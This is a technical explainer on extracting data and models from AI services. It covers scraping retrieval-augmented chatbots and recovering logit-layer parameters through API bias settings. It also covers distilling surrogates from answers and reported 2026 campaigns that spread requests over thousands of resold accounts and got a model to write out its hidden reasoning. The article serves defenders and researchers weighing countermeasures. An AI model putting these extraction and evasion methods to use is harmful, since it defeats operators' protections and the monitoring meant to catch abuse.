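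| Doctor–patient conversations | 209 | 568 | 2,434 |
| Scientific papers | 457 | 1,163 | 3,330 |
| Covid-19 research | 1,107 | 4,040 | Not reached in 5,000 |

Retrieval doesn't follow the formula because it returns the passages closest to a question. Some passages are close to many questions and come up repeatedly, while others rarely appear. The attacker's questions also tend to cluster around a few subjects. In Qi and colleagues' benchmark, when the questions were random sentences written by a language model, only 12% of the retrieved passages were new. Random draws from a collection of tens of thousands of passages would at first be almost all new.

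The operator's settings also affect how much a scraper can collect. When Yao and colleagues changed the victim's embedding model, RAGCrawler's coverage of the Covid-19 collection after 1,000 questions rose from 49% to 77%. Raising k from 5 to 20 increased coverage from about 28% to more than 60%. A smaller k slows a scraper, but it also gives honest users answers based on fewer sources.

In these tests the formula overestimated the speed of scraping, so it is a cautious guide for an operator. But an attacker who avoids repeats could scrape faster than it predicts. At most, q queries can reveal qk passages. With k = 10, even a perfect scraper would need 90,000 queries to see 90% of a million passages, and that much traffic is hard to hide in one account. Small collections don't have this protection. In three of the four tests, fewer than 500 questions retrieved half the documents.

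### Controlling what retrieval returns

The surest way to keep a passage out of a chatbot's answer is to keep it out of the prompt. Access control does this by checking what each user may read, and it works best when the database does the checking. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of defences, cites an experiment in which a system that fetched the closest-matching passages before checking permissions exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of basic queries. In another experiment, leakage between customers fell from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries when the database itself refused to return other customers' rows.

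This depends on accurate labels, which staff have to keep up to date. If a document is labelled too strictly, an employee may be unable to find it. Some systems instead use a language model or another learned filter to infer what a user may see, but this is less reliable. According to the survey, one confidentiality filter's recall fell to 74% when users did not name the project they were asking about, so it missed about a quarter of what it should have caught.

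Access control does not stop users from scraping documents they are allowed to read. Every visitor to a public chatbot has the same permissions, so the operator can only leave out what the public should not see, and a competitor can still scrape the rest.

A relevance threshold discards passages that are not similar enough to the question, even if they are among the closest k. It works well against strange queries. In the benchmark, it cut the share of DGEA's retrieved passages that were new from 61% to 24%. CopyBreak's share fell only from 27% to 22%, and IKEA's rose from 25% to 31%, perhaps because the threshold also removed repeats. Natural questions about the right subject are similar to the documents, so the passages they retrieve pass the threshold.

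At a stricter cosine similarity threshold of 0.5 or 0.7, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction, nearly every attack retrieved almost nothing new. But recall, the share of relevant passages that retrieval finds, fell steeply, so honest users with vague or unusual questions would get poor answers or none.

Wang and colleagues tried a harsher defence against IKEA, replacing some of the retrieved passages with unrelated ones. Replacing a tenth of them reduced IKEA's efficiency on the Pokémon collection from 61% to 13%, but it also reduced the chatbot's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 94% to zero. Random guessing would have scored above zero, so the chatbot had probably stopped answering.

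### Limiting what an answer repeats

An operator can instead let the model read a passage but limit how much of it reaches the user, usually by instructing the model to summarise what it retrieves and include only what the question requires. On a Vietnamese medical collection in Qi and colleagues' benchmark, this reduced the overlap between DGEA's answers and the original text from 99% to 13%. On a Chinese one, the overlap fell only from 53% to 21%. IKEA's overlap was already below 2% on both, so the instruction could reduce it very little.

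How well a summary serves honest users depends on the subject. A summary of how to reset a router is often better than the manual's text. Someone who asks about a contract, a dosage or a legal deadline may need the exact wording, and a summary can drop the condition that matters. Filtering questions can also make answers worse. Wang and colleagues' three input defences hardly changed the chatbot's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about Pokémon, but the similarity of its free-text answers to the correct ones fell from 0.67 to 0.57.

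SAGE, one of the defences in the benchmark's additional tests, rewrites the whole collection in advance so that the model never sees the original wording. It protected the text better than summaries did, though the attackers' results still scored 53 out of 100 for similarity in meaning. Qi and colleagues estimate that rewriting the 517,000 Enron emails would cost about $6,100 and take more than ten days. They consider this impractical for large collections, but the owner of a valuable archive might be willing to pay little more than a cent per email. Frequent updates would raise the cost, and any mistake in the rewriting would reach every user. Breaking documents into short statements of fact, as some systems do, weakened protection by giving attackers more private information per token.

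Planted markers help an operator notice copying. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) presents CanaryRAG, which inserts special tokens into retrieved documents and uses them to detect extraction while the chatbot is running. The paper reports that extraction becomes much less successful, with a negligible effect on speed and ordinary tasks. CanaryRAG is meant to prevent attackers from reconstructing a whole collection, and the paper does not guarantee that it protects any single fact. The marker is less likely to appear if an attack collects only paraphrases.

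An operator can also plant an entire decoy document with invented facts. If those facts later appear in a rival's chatbot, they are evidence of copying, even if the rival has changed the wording. But an honest customer's question may also retrieve the decoy and lead the operator's chatbot to present an invented fact as true, so operators should choose facts that would do no harm.

Checking both questions and answers helps but does not fully prevent document extraction. *SNAPRAG* (2026), an attack that constructs its queries without a language model, still extracted documents from systems that moderated both. It was the most effective attack on four of the five systems tested.

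### Capping how much one user sees

Scrapers need to see much of the collection, whatever questions they ask, so one defense is to cap the share of it that each user may see. Unlike an ordinary rate limit, this cap counts distinct passages instead of requests, so a scraper reaches it quickly, while someone who asks twenty questions about one product uses little of the allowance.

Suppose a collection has 10,000 passages, k is 5, and each user may see 500 distinct passages, or 5% of the total. A user would have to ask at least 100 questions to reach the cap, so most customers would never notice it. A researcher or support agent who uses the chatbot all day might reach it within a week and would need a way to request more.

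The cap limits a scraper with one account to 5% of the collection, but the scraper can open more accounts. If each account receives a random 5%, A accounts together receive 1 − 0.95^A of the collection, so 45 accounts are enough for 90%. If no two accounts receive the same passage, 18 are enough. If the chatbot requires no login, the operator may not be able to count accounts.

*FactGate* (2026), a gateway that limits how much data an AI agent can draw from a database, shows further difficulties. It counts the records a caller receives but not what the caller can infer from them, and it assumes that the identity attached to each request is genuine. It also reports how much of the allowance each query has used. This is convenient for honest callers, but it reveals how far a query overlapped with earlier ones, which a scraper could use to avoid repeats.

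Some proposals limit the use of each document instead. *From One Query to Many* (2026) surveys systems that give each document a privacy budget. Every answer uses up part of the budget of the documents it draws on, and a document becomes unavailable when its budget runs out. This protects a single record from repeated probing, but it is poorly suited to stopping scraping, because a scraper who spreads questions over separate documents exhausts none of their budgets. Honest users are affected more, since the documents that many people need become unavailable first.

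*Five Queries Are Enough* (2026), a study of attacks that reveal whether a particular document is in a collection, suggests a milder response. If a user's questions keep retrieving the same document within a short period, the system could ask for stronger authentication, give shorter and vaguer answers, or temporarily refuse to answer. The study calls this "not a complete solution". This defense would flag a customer who asked several follow-up questions about one contract but miss a scraper who moved on to a new document each time.

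## Copying a model from its answers

Limiting how many documents each visitor sees does not protect the model, because an attacker can copy it using answers that draw on no documents. Model extraction takes two forms. Parameter recovery treats the answers as equations and solves them for the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The result can be almost exact, but published attacks on commercial language models have recovered no more than the last layer. Behavioural extraction trains a surrogate model to answer in the same way, without recovering the parameters. It works on any service that returns text, though researchers disagree about how much ability the surrogate acquires.

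### Solving for the parameters of a simple model

By 2016, several companies offered online services where customers could train small prediction models, and some let customers charge others for each query. The services returned a probability with each prediction, such as a 73% chance that a borrower will repay. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that attackers could use these probabilities to copy the models.

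Their simplest target was logistic regression, a common method for yes-or-no predictions. The model multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight, adds a constant β, and converts the sum into a probability p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

Here x is the list of inputs and w the list of weights. Rearranging gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β

The attacker chose x and the service returned p, so the only unknowns are the d weights and the constant. Each query gives one linear equation in these unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough to solve for them if the equations are linearly independent.

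Suppose a model has two inputs. The query (0, 0) returns 0.119, and the left side of the equation comes to −2, so β is −2. The query (1, 0) returns 0.269, which gives −1, so the first weight is 1. The query (0, 1) returns 0.731, which gives 1, so the second weight is 3. After these three queries, the attacker has the whole model.

Copying the logistic regression models tested by Tramèr and colleagues took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than 10 cents on Google's service. The cost does not depend on how much data the owner used for training, so an expensive model can be as cheap to copy as a trivial one. The attack also worked on a small neural network with 2,225 parameters, although its equations cannot be solved directly and the attacker has to approximate a solution. After 11,125 queries, the copy agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs. Returning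 only the predicted category, without probabilities, did not prevent extraction but increased the number of queries needed by up to 100 times.

### What output scores reveal about a language model

These methods do not work on large language models. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) lists three obstacles. A language model accepts only tokens, so the attacker can't change an input by a tiny amount and see how the output changes. It is also vastly larger than the models attacked earlier, and its layers contain operations that earlier attacks could not handle. Carlini and colleagues therefore targeted only the last layer.

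Before choosing a token, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of h numbers, called the hidden state. The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to produce a score, called a logit, for each token. A further step turns the logits into probabilities. The number h, the model's width, is usually a few thousand, while the vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens. Companies keep the width secret, partly because it gives an idea of the model's total size.

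An attacker can work out the width, h, from the scores because every list of scores is a combination of the same h columns of W. If h were 2, an attacker who had seen two different lists of 100,000 scores could reproduce any third by combining them. With a larger h, the lists from the first h prompts each add new information, and every later list is a combination of those. The attacker collects lists until a new one adds nothing, and the number collected before that one is the width.

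Rounding errors make this limit hard to see, so Carlini and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which ranks the independent directions in the data by size. The sizes drop sharply after the last direction that isn't caused by rounding. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the method estimated a width of 2,047.

The same calculation recovers the layer itself, but only as the product WG, where G is an unknown h × h matrix. The attacker can't determine G from the scores alone, because a model with WG in place of W and its hidden states multiplied by G⁻¹ would produce identical scores.

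No commercial API returned the full list of scores. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens, and let customers steer the output by adding a "logit bias" to the scores of chosen tokens. The attacker used both features. Adding a large bias to four tokens pushed them into the top five alongside the token that would normally have come first, and the attacker could then calculate how far each one's original score was below that token's. Finding the width, h, takes slightly more than h scores from each of slightly more than h prompts. At four scores per query, that is roughly h²/4 queries, or about a million for a width of 2,048.

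With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five of its models.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

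OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were right and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. At about the same time, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) used the same weakness to estimate the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, for less than $1,000.

The last layer alone is not enough to run a model. In the smallest LLaMA model, it contains about 131 million (32,000 × 4,096) of the roughly 7 billion parameters, or about 2%. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequence of learning this layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to the one before it. The result mattered because nobody had previously extracted exact parameters from a commercial language model through its API.

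OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response, to block the attack or make it more expensive. One defence Carlini and colleagues had suggested was to refuse any request that both sets a bias and asks for probabilities. An attacker can still raise a token's bias until the model outputs that token, and the bias needed shows how far the token's score was below the top one, but this costs about ten times as much. Removing the bias setting would be simpler, but some customers use it to restrict a model's output to permitted words.

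### What parameter recovery can still do

The attack depends on settings that fewer services now offer. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) reports that OpenAI's API still let users work out any token's probability in June 2025, using the bias setting and the probability of the most likely token. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) lists GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude as returning no probabilities, Microsoft's Azure service as returning the top five, and GPT-4 and Google's Gemini the top 20. Older models may therefore be more exposed than newer ones from the same company.

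Companies that host an open model themselves have to consider the bias setting separately. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) showed that the setting can leak scores even when the service returns only the chosen token. Earlier attacks of this kind recovered the differences between scores but not their absolute level, because scores of 30 and 28 give the same probabilities as 29.875 and 27.875. Computers store scores with limited precision, and the gap between neighbouring values doubles at each power of two. If the attacker adds biases that bring the scores close to 32, the two cases round differently, which can change the chosen token.

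Chen and Gong needed at most 52 queries to recover two scores exactly, under stated assumptions about the arithmetic. A version of the attack worked on all 128 test inputs to a small Qwen model under each of three widely used serving programs: vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp. In a separate test, they recovered the last layer of a very small model, 512 tokens by 64 numbers, again up to an unknown matrix. They also tested a fix in which the server subtracts the highest score from all the others before adding the biases. This removes the leak, and in their tests the model still chose the same tokens.

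An attacker could in principle narrow down the unknown matrix G. Most language models scale the hidden state to a fixed length just before the last layer, so all hidden states lie on a sphere, which the last layer stretches into an ellipse with thousands of dimensions. Fitting an ellipse to the outputs could eliminate about half of the unknown numbers in G, but this takes roughly h²/2 outputs, each of which can require many queries. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) puts the cost at about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo, and more than $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model at GPT-4 Turbo's price. By the paper's rough extrapolation, the fitting itself would take thousands of years for the largest of these models. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) still describes the cost as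 high in practice.

In a laboratory experiment, Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*) recovered a complete transformer block, the unit that a language model repeats dozens of times. The largest block they tested had just over a million parameters, and they needed between a quarter and half a query per parameter. At the precision common in commercial systems, the copy's output differed from the original's by less than 1%. However, the block was synthetic, and they could feed it any numbers and read its numerical output directly. A customer of an inference API can only send text, and receives text computed by all the blocks together.

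An operator who offers neither probabilities nor token biases removes what these attacks on language models rely on, though Carlini and colleagues warn that other settings, such as randomness controls, might also leak scores. Public chatbots rarely expose any of these settings, but anyone can still train a model on their answers.

### From a list of questions to a surrogate

Behavioural extraction begins with choosing questions. An attacker can take them from public collections, generate them from templates, or follow up on earlier answers. The questions determine what the surrogate can learn, so an attacker who only wants a model that drafts contracts will ask about contracts.

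The attacker then sends each question q to the victim model and stores the answer r. Some attackers clean the answers first, for instance by keeping only the final result. The questions and answers form the training set.

The surrogate usually starts as an open model that already has command of the language and much general knowledge. In the most common form of training, supervised fine-tuning, a program adjusts its parameters to make the victim's answers more probable. For an answer made up of the tokens r₁ to r_T, it minimises

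−Σ log P(r_t | q, r₁ … r_{t−1})

The sum is over all the tokens in the answer, and P is the probability the surrogate gives to the victim's next token, given the question and the answer so far. The higher these probabilities are, the smaller the sum and the less training changes the surrogate. The attacker does not need the victim's own probabilities, because the text already contains the tokens the victim produced.

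Finally, the attacker tests the copy, and the right test depends on what the copy is for. Accuracy is the share of questions the copy answers correctly. Fidelity is how closely its answers match the victim's, including the victim's mistakes. A company that wants a cheap model for its own product cares about accuracy, while fidelity is more useful to someone who plans to search the copy for weaknesses the victim may share.

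A high score after training does not show that the attacker gained anything. Suppose the victim scores 80% on a test and the surrogate scores 65%. That looks like four fifths of the victim's ability. If the surrogate already scored 60% before training, though, the attack has closed only a quarter of the gap. The share of the gap closed is

(after − before) / (victim − before)

so it takes three measurements to judge an extraction attack.

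Only the questions and answers pass through the operator's systems. The attacker trains and tests the copy on their own machines, where the operator cannot see or interrupt the work.

### Six methods under the same conditions

Researchers who introduce an extraction method usually test it on their own choice of models and questions, so results are hard to compare across papers. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared six methods in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, as part of a benchmark that also covers defences. The victim was Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and the surrogate was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, both open models from Meta. They allowed each method 1,000 queries to the victim, which returned only text.

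Four of the methods took their questions from the same pool of 100,000. Of these, 80% were real users' requests to chatbots, and the rest came from 11 public question sets in subjects such as mathematics and science. SeqKD, the simplest method, trains the surrogate directly on the victim's answers. SODA starts from a finished SeqKD surrogate, pairs its answers with the victim's, and trains it to prefer the victim's. LoRD has the surrogate write two candidate answers and repeatedly compares them with the victim's during training. GAD trains a second model to distinguish the victim's answers from the surrogate's, and trains the surrogate to produce answers that the second model classifies as the victim's.

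The other two methods construct their own questions. Model Leeching puts questions from the pool into templates and keeps only the parsed answer, discarding the explanation around it. QEDKS began with three questions and used them to generate 498 more from templates and 499 follow-ups.

Liu and colleagues measured accuracy as the average over six standard tests. To measure fidelity, they gave the victim and each surrogate 3,000 other prompts and used BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning, to compare their answers. They rescaled the scores so that identical answers get 1 and unrelated ones about 0. They also measured how often an answer repeats a sequence of four tokens.

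| Method | Accuracy | Fidelity | Repeated sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | 61.1% | 0.338 | 12% |
| SeqKD | 61.1% | 0.337 | 12% |
| Model Leeching | 61.1% | 0.073 | 6% |
| QEDKS | 59.1% | 0.349 | 12% |
| LoRD | 57.4% | 0.289 | 19% |
| GAD | 55.8% | 0.148 | 56% |

The elaborate methods did no better than plain training on the answers. *“Yes, My LoRD.” Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation* (2025), which introduced LoRD, reports that the method achieved superior results against commercial models and can reduce the number of queries required. LoRD came fifth in the benchmark. Both results may be correct, since the victim models and questions differed, but the newest published attack is not necessarily the most dangerous.

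Model Leeching tied for the best accuracy but had the lowest fidelity of the six. Its surrogate had trained on bare answers, so it could solve the tasks without writing like the victim. The averages also hide large differences between tests. GAD had the best score on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), at 86%, but the worst on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), at 35%. Random guessing on MMLU's four-option questions would score about 25%.

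Small differences in the table mean little, because with this number of test questions, chance can easily move an average by half a percentage point. Variation between experiments may matter more. Elsewhere in the benchmark, Liu and colleagues report 58.3% for SeqKD with the same two models and the same budget, almost three points below the figure in the table.

The ranking also changed with the models. In experiments with Alibaba's Qwen models, the victim was Qwen2.5 72B Instruct and the surrogate was Qwen2.5 7B, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. QEDKS scored 63.3%, compared with about 57.6% for SeqKD and SODA. Its lead may be due more to heavier training than to its questions. QEDKS made two passes over its training data with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, while SeqKD made one pass with a learning rate ten times lower. Heavier training is likely to help a surrogate that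 is still poor at answering questions, but it can harm one that already answers them well.

### The missing score before extraction

Liu and colleagues do not report the victim's accuracy or the surrogate's accuracy before the attack, so readers cannot tell how much of the gap between them each method closed. Without the surrogate's starting accuracy, a result of 61% could be a large gain, no gain or a loss.

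Their results for a smaller budget provide a rough substitute. After 100 queries, the SeqKD surrogate scored 60.7%. SeqKD updates the parameters once for every 32 examples, so this surrogate had received only three or four small updates and must have been close to its original state. The remaining 900 queries added less than half a point, which is within the range of chance. Fidelity after 100 queries was also similar across four methods with quite different training data, ranging from 0.337 to 0.350. The most likely explanation is that the surrogate started at about that level, because Meta had built both models and they already answered alike.

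*Llamba* (2025), another laboratory's study of distillation into a different type of model, reports scores for Llama 3.1 8B, apparently in the same instruction-trained version. Four of its tests also appear in the benchmark.

| Test | Untouched model (*Llamba*) | After SeqKD | After Model Leeching |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 55.1% | 51.9% | 56.0% |
| HellaSwag (likeliest continuation of a text) | 79.3% | 72.2% | 72.2% |
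| MMLU (exam questions) | 68.0% | 58.6% | 63.4% |
| WinoGrande (what a word refers to) | 73.9% | 67.3% | 65.4% |

Across the six methods, only one of the 24 scores on these tests was higher than the untouched model's, by less than one point. This does not prove that extraction made the surrogate worse, because the two laboratories used different test set-ups and question formatting can shift such scores by several points. But neither comparison gives any sign that 1,000 answers made the surrogate more capable.

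This also limits what the benchmark can show about defences. If an attack transfers almost no ability even without a defence, the benchmark can barely measure how well a defence prevents the transfer.

### Whether more queries make a better copy

When an attacker copies a logistic regression model, each additional answer brings the copy closer to the original by supplying an equation that removes one unknown, until none is left. Liu and colleagues tested whether more answers also improve copies of language models by running four of their methods with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries.

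| Method | Accuracy at 100 | At 1,000 | At 10,000 | Fidelity at 100 | At 1,000 | At 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.7% | 61.1% | 60.5% | 0.343 | 0.337 | 0.139 |
| SODA | 60.9% | 61.1% | 61.4% | 0.344 | 0.338 | 0.159 |
| QEDKS | 59.9% | 59.1% | 57.7% | 0.350 | 0.349 | 0.350 |
| Model Leeching | 61.7% | 61.1% | 56.3% | 0.337 | 0.073 | −0.009 |

A hundredfold increase in queries improved SODA's accuracy by about half a point. The other three surrogates ended up less accurate than they had been after 100 queries, and Model Leeching's surrogate lost more than five points. Fidelity fell sharply for every method except QEDKS.

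With competent selection, 10,000 answers are at least as useful to an attacker as 100, because the attacker can discard the other 9,900. At the largest budget, 46% of the four-token sequences in the SeqKD surrogate's answers were repeats, up from 12%. So much repetition probably means that training damaged the model, and a different training recipe might have avoided the damage. Liu and colleagues kept the settings fixed for every budget and always used the final version of the surrogate. This makes the comparison fair, but an attacker would try several recipes, save intermediate versions and keep the best.

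An operator who knows only the number of queries also can't tell how varied the attacker's data is. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) separates the query budget, the total number of calls to the victim, from the data budget, the number of distinct prompts the attacker has. An attacker with 1,000 prompts can send each one ten times and keep the best answer, while another can send 10,000 different prompts once each. Both make 10,000 calls, but the first gets better answers to fewer prompts.

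Even the largest budget in the benchmark, 10,000 answers, is small. Liu and colleagues capped each answer at 1,536 tokens, so those answers contain at most about 15 million tokens, and AI companies have reported larger campaigns against their own models. More queries did not automatically produce a better copy in the benchmark, but it did not test what a well-run campaign with a hundred times as many queries could achieve.

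### How much ability a copy acquires

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), which examined open models trained to imitate ChatGPT, is the best-known argument that imitation is mostly superficial. The models picked up ChatGPT's style and persona and became better at following instructions, but they improved much less at factual accuracy, programming and problem solving. Paid human raters had trouble noticing the difference, because a confident, well-organised answer looks competent even when it is wrong. The paper concluded that companies can protect their lead by building better base models, since fine-tuning on a rival's answers does not make up for a weak base model.

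More recent work treats the transfer of ability as established. *Watermark Basins* (2026) lists several kinds of model output that can transfer ability to another model, including instructions, reasoning, feedback on other answers, and records of agents at work. It describes reasoning models as the most exposed, because a surrogate can learn from each step of their working. It summarises earlier research and gives no figures of its own for the size of the effect. It cites DeepSeek's 2025 report on its reasoning model R1, among other research. DeepSeek trained smaller open models on R1's output, which it had the right to do, and they became much better at mathematics.

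These findings conflict less than they seem, because the training data differed. Ordinary chat answers mainly teach a surrogate what a good answer looks like. Worked solutions also teach it how to reach one, using methods that may solve many other problems. Factual knowledge is probably the hardest to copy in bulk. A surrogate learns little about one drug's side effects from an answer about another's, so an attacker would need answers about nearly every drug, much as a scraper needs to retrieve nearly every document.

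The surrogate's base model matters too. *The False Promise* itself points out that a group with an equally good base model can easily copy another model's persona and behaviour without paying people to write training examples. When the paper appeared, the open models available for imitation were much weaker than ChatGPT. An attacker who starts from a strong open model today has less general ability to acquire, and can use the stolen answers for the few things the victim does better, such as long programming tasks. Standard tests like those in the benchmark could miss such a gain because the surrogate already does well on them.

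Liu and colleagues' experiment covers only part of this question. About 80% of their pool was ordinary chat requests, the victim was not a dedicated reasoning model, and the surrogate came from the same family as the victim. Their results fit the older view that a modest number of chat answers adds little ability, but the experiment did not test the kind of data that is dangerous according to the newer view.

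A more decisive experiment would measure the victim and the surrogate before training, on tests where the victim is clearly ahead. It would also train an identical surrogate on a free open model's answers to the same questions. If both surrogates improved equally, the attacker would have gained nothing by stealing the victim's answers. If only the surrogate trained on the victim's answers improved, the difference between the two surrogates would measure what the victim had lost.

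## How large campaigns spread across accounts and proxies

The largest extraction attempts in Liu and colleagues' benchmark used 10,000 answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting more than 16 million answers. A single account sending that many requests would be easy to spot, so the laboratories allegedly used resellers to get thousands of accounts and spread the requests across them. Most of the public evidence about such campaigns comes from the US government and the companies that say they were victims.

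### The accusations

The first suspect was DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models for anyone to download. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly connected with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. After DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models.

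Three American companies made accusations in February 2026. On 12 February, OpenAI sent US lawmakers a memo accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). OpenAI alleged, in passages quoted by Just Security, that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation and had evaded its access restrictions through third-party routers that hid the source of the requests. Google described an attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, according to Uren's *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic published its report on 23 February.

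In April, a White House memo accused foreign entities, "principally based in China", of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to copy American models. In July, Michael Kratsios, head of the White House's science and technology office, accused the Beijing company Moonshot AI of distilling Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). In September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies named six companies and wrote that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

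On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract "protected reasoning", the intermediate working that OpenAI hides from users. The attackers copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and got the model to write it out as plain text. OpenAI has since fixed the fault.

| Date in 2026 | Who makes the allegation | Against whom | Reported scale |
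|---|---|---|---|
| February | Google | Not stated | 100,000 queries |
| 12 February | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Not stated |
| 23 February | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax | Over 16 million exchanges, about 24,000 accounts |
| 8 September | NSA, CISA and FBI | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.AI | Billions of tokens in millions of requests since at least late 2024 |
| 30 September | OpenAI | People working for Moonshot AI, for part of the activity | 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users in two days |

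These figures measure different things. Anthropic counted exchanges, each a prompt with its answer. OpenAI's 16,000 prompts were attempts, and *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, notes that OpenAI did not say how many succeeded.

Anthropic attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax allegedly concentrated on programming and tool use, and Moonshot on those subjects as well as images and computer control. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, and a laboratory can use such grades to reward its own model during training. A grade may be only a few tokens long, so a small number of exchanges can still be valuable.

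### Transfer stations and account clusters

Anthropic does not sell access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, so a Chinese laboratory needs an intermediary, such as the relays that serve individual programmers. The NSA, CISA and FBI call these intermediaries "transfer stations".

The laboratory needs only one connection, to the reseller. For each request, the reseller's software picks an account from its pool and forwards the request under that account's credentials, usually through a proxy. The model's provider sees what look like thousands of separate customers, each asking for a modest amount of work. The pool is an account cluster, meaning a group of accounts under one operator that each stay below the limits.

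Anthropic calls these networks "hydra clusters" and says one of them managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Some of the accounts were on Anthropic's own API and others on cloud platforms that also offer Claude. A cloud platform adds another company between the caller and the model's developer, and that company may hold the billing details that would link two accounts. Aggregators, which offer models from many developers through one API, can hide still more because, according to the agencies, they automatically obscure information about the user.

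The agencies also describe software that switches to another route as soon as a provider blocks the current one. To save money, some companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.

Traffic from a reseller's other customers can make extraction harder to detect. If an account sends 22 extraction requests a day for a laboratory and 66 requests for programmers building software, three quarters of its traffic is ordinary, and a check on the account as a whole may find nothing unusual. Anthropic says the network with 20,000 accounts mixed its traffic this way.

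The laboratories' prompts can also look innocent individually. Anthropic gives the example of an instruction to act as an expert data analyst and support every conclusion with complete reasoning, which any business might write. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts and all targeted the same narrow ability.

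A scheme that Anthropic alleged in September would lack even that clue. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports the company's claim that Chinese laboratories forwarded their own customers' prompts to Claude and presented the answers as their own. If so, real users wrote the prompts, which would be as varied in subject as those sent to any popular chatbot. Anthropic says the practice also exposed sensitive military and government data, since customers did not know where their prompts were going.

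### How little each account has to send

The 24,000 accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, for a total of 16 million. Anthropic does not say how long the campaigns lasted. The average account would have sent about 95 requests a day over a week, 22 a day over a month, or seven a day over three months. None of these rates would look unusual for a programmer who uses a coding agent.

Some accounts made far more exchanges than the average. Anthropic says that Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges. Even with 999 accounts, each would have averaged about 3,400 exchanges, five times the overall figure, or 113 a day over a month. With 300 accounts, the average would be more than 11,000 exchanges, or almost 380 a day. A limit on each account might therefore catch only part of a campaign.

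The campaign OpenAI reported was spread more thinly. At its peak, on 24 and 25 July, about 4,000 users sent 16,000 prompts, an average of two per user per day. A limit low enough to stop an account sending two prompts a day would make the service unusable.

Lower limits do force an attacker to use more accounts. To collect X answers in T days with a limit of L requests per account per day, an attacker needs at least

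X / (L × T)

accounts. For 13 million answers in 90 days, a limit of 100 a day requires about 1,440 accounts, and a limit of 20 requires about 7,200. Whether that is a serious obstacle depends on what another account costs, which identity checks can raise.

### Banning accounts faster than resellers replace them

Banning one account achieves little, because resellers have others ready. Replacements for the accounts that Anthropic banned appeared within hours, according to Just Security. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes how the company looks for links between accounts and in their requests, then bans the whole group if it decides that the group has broken the rules. 日本時事新聞 reports that these bans affect between several thousand and tens of thousands of accounts a week, and that the number rose sharply during the summer.

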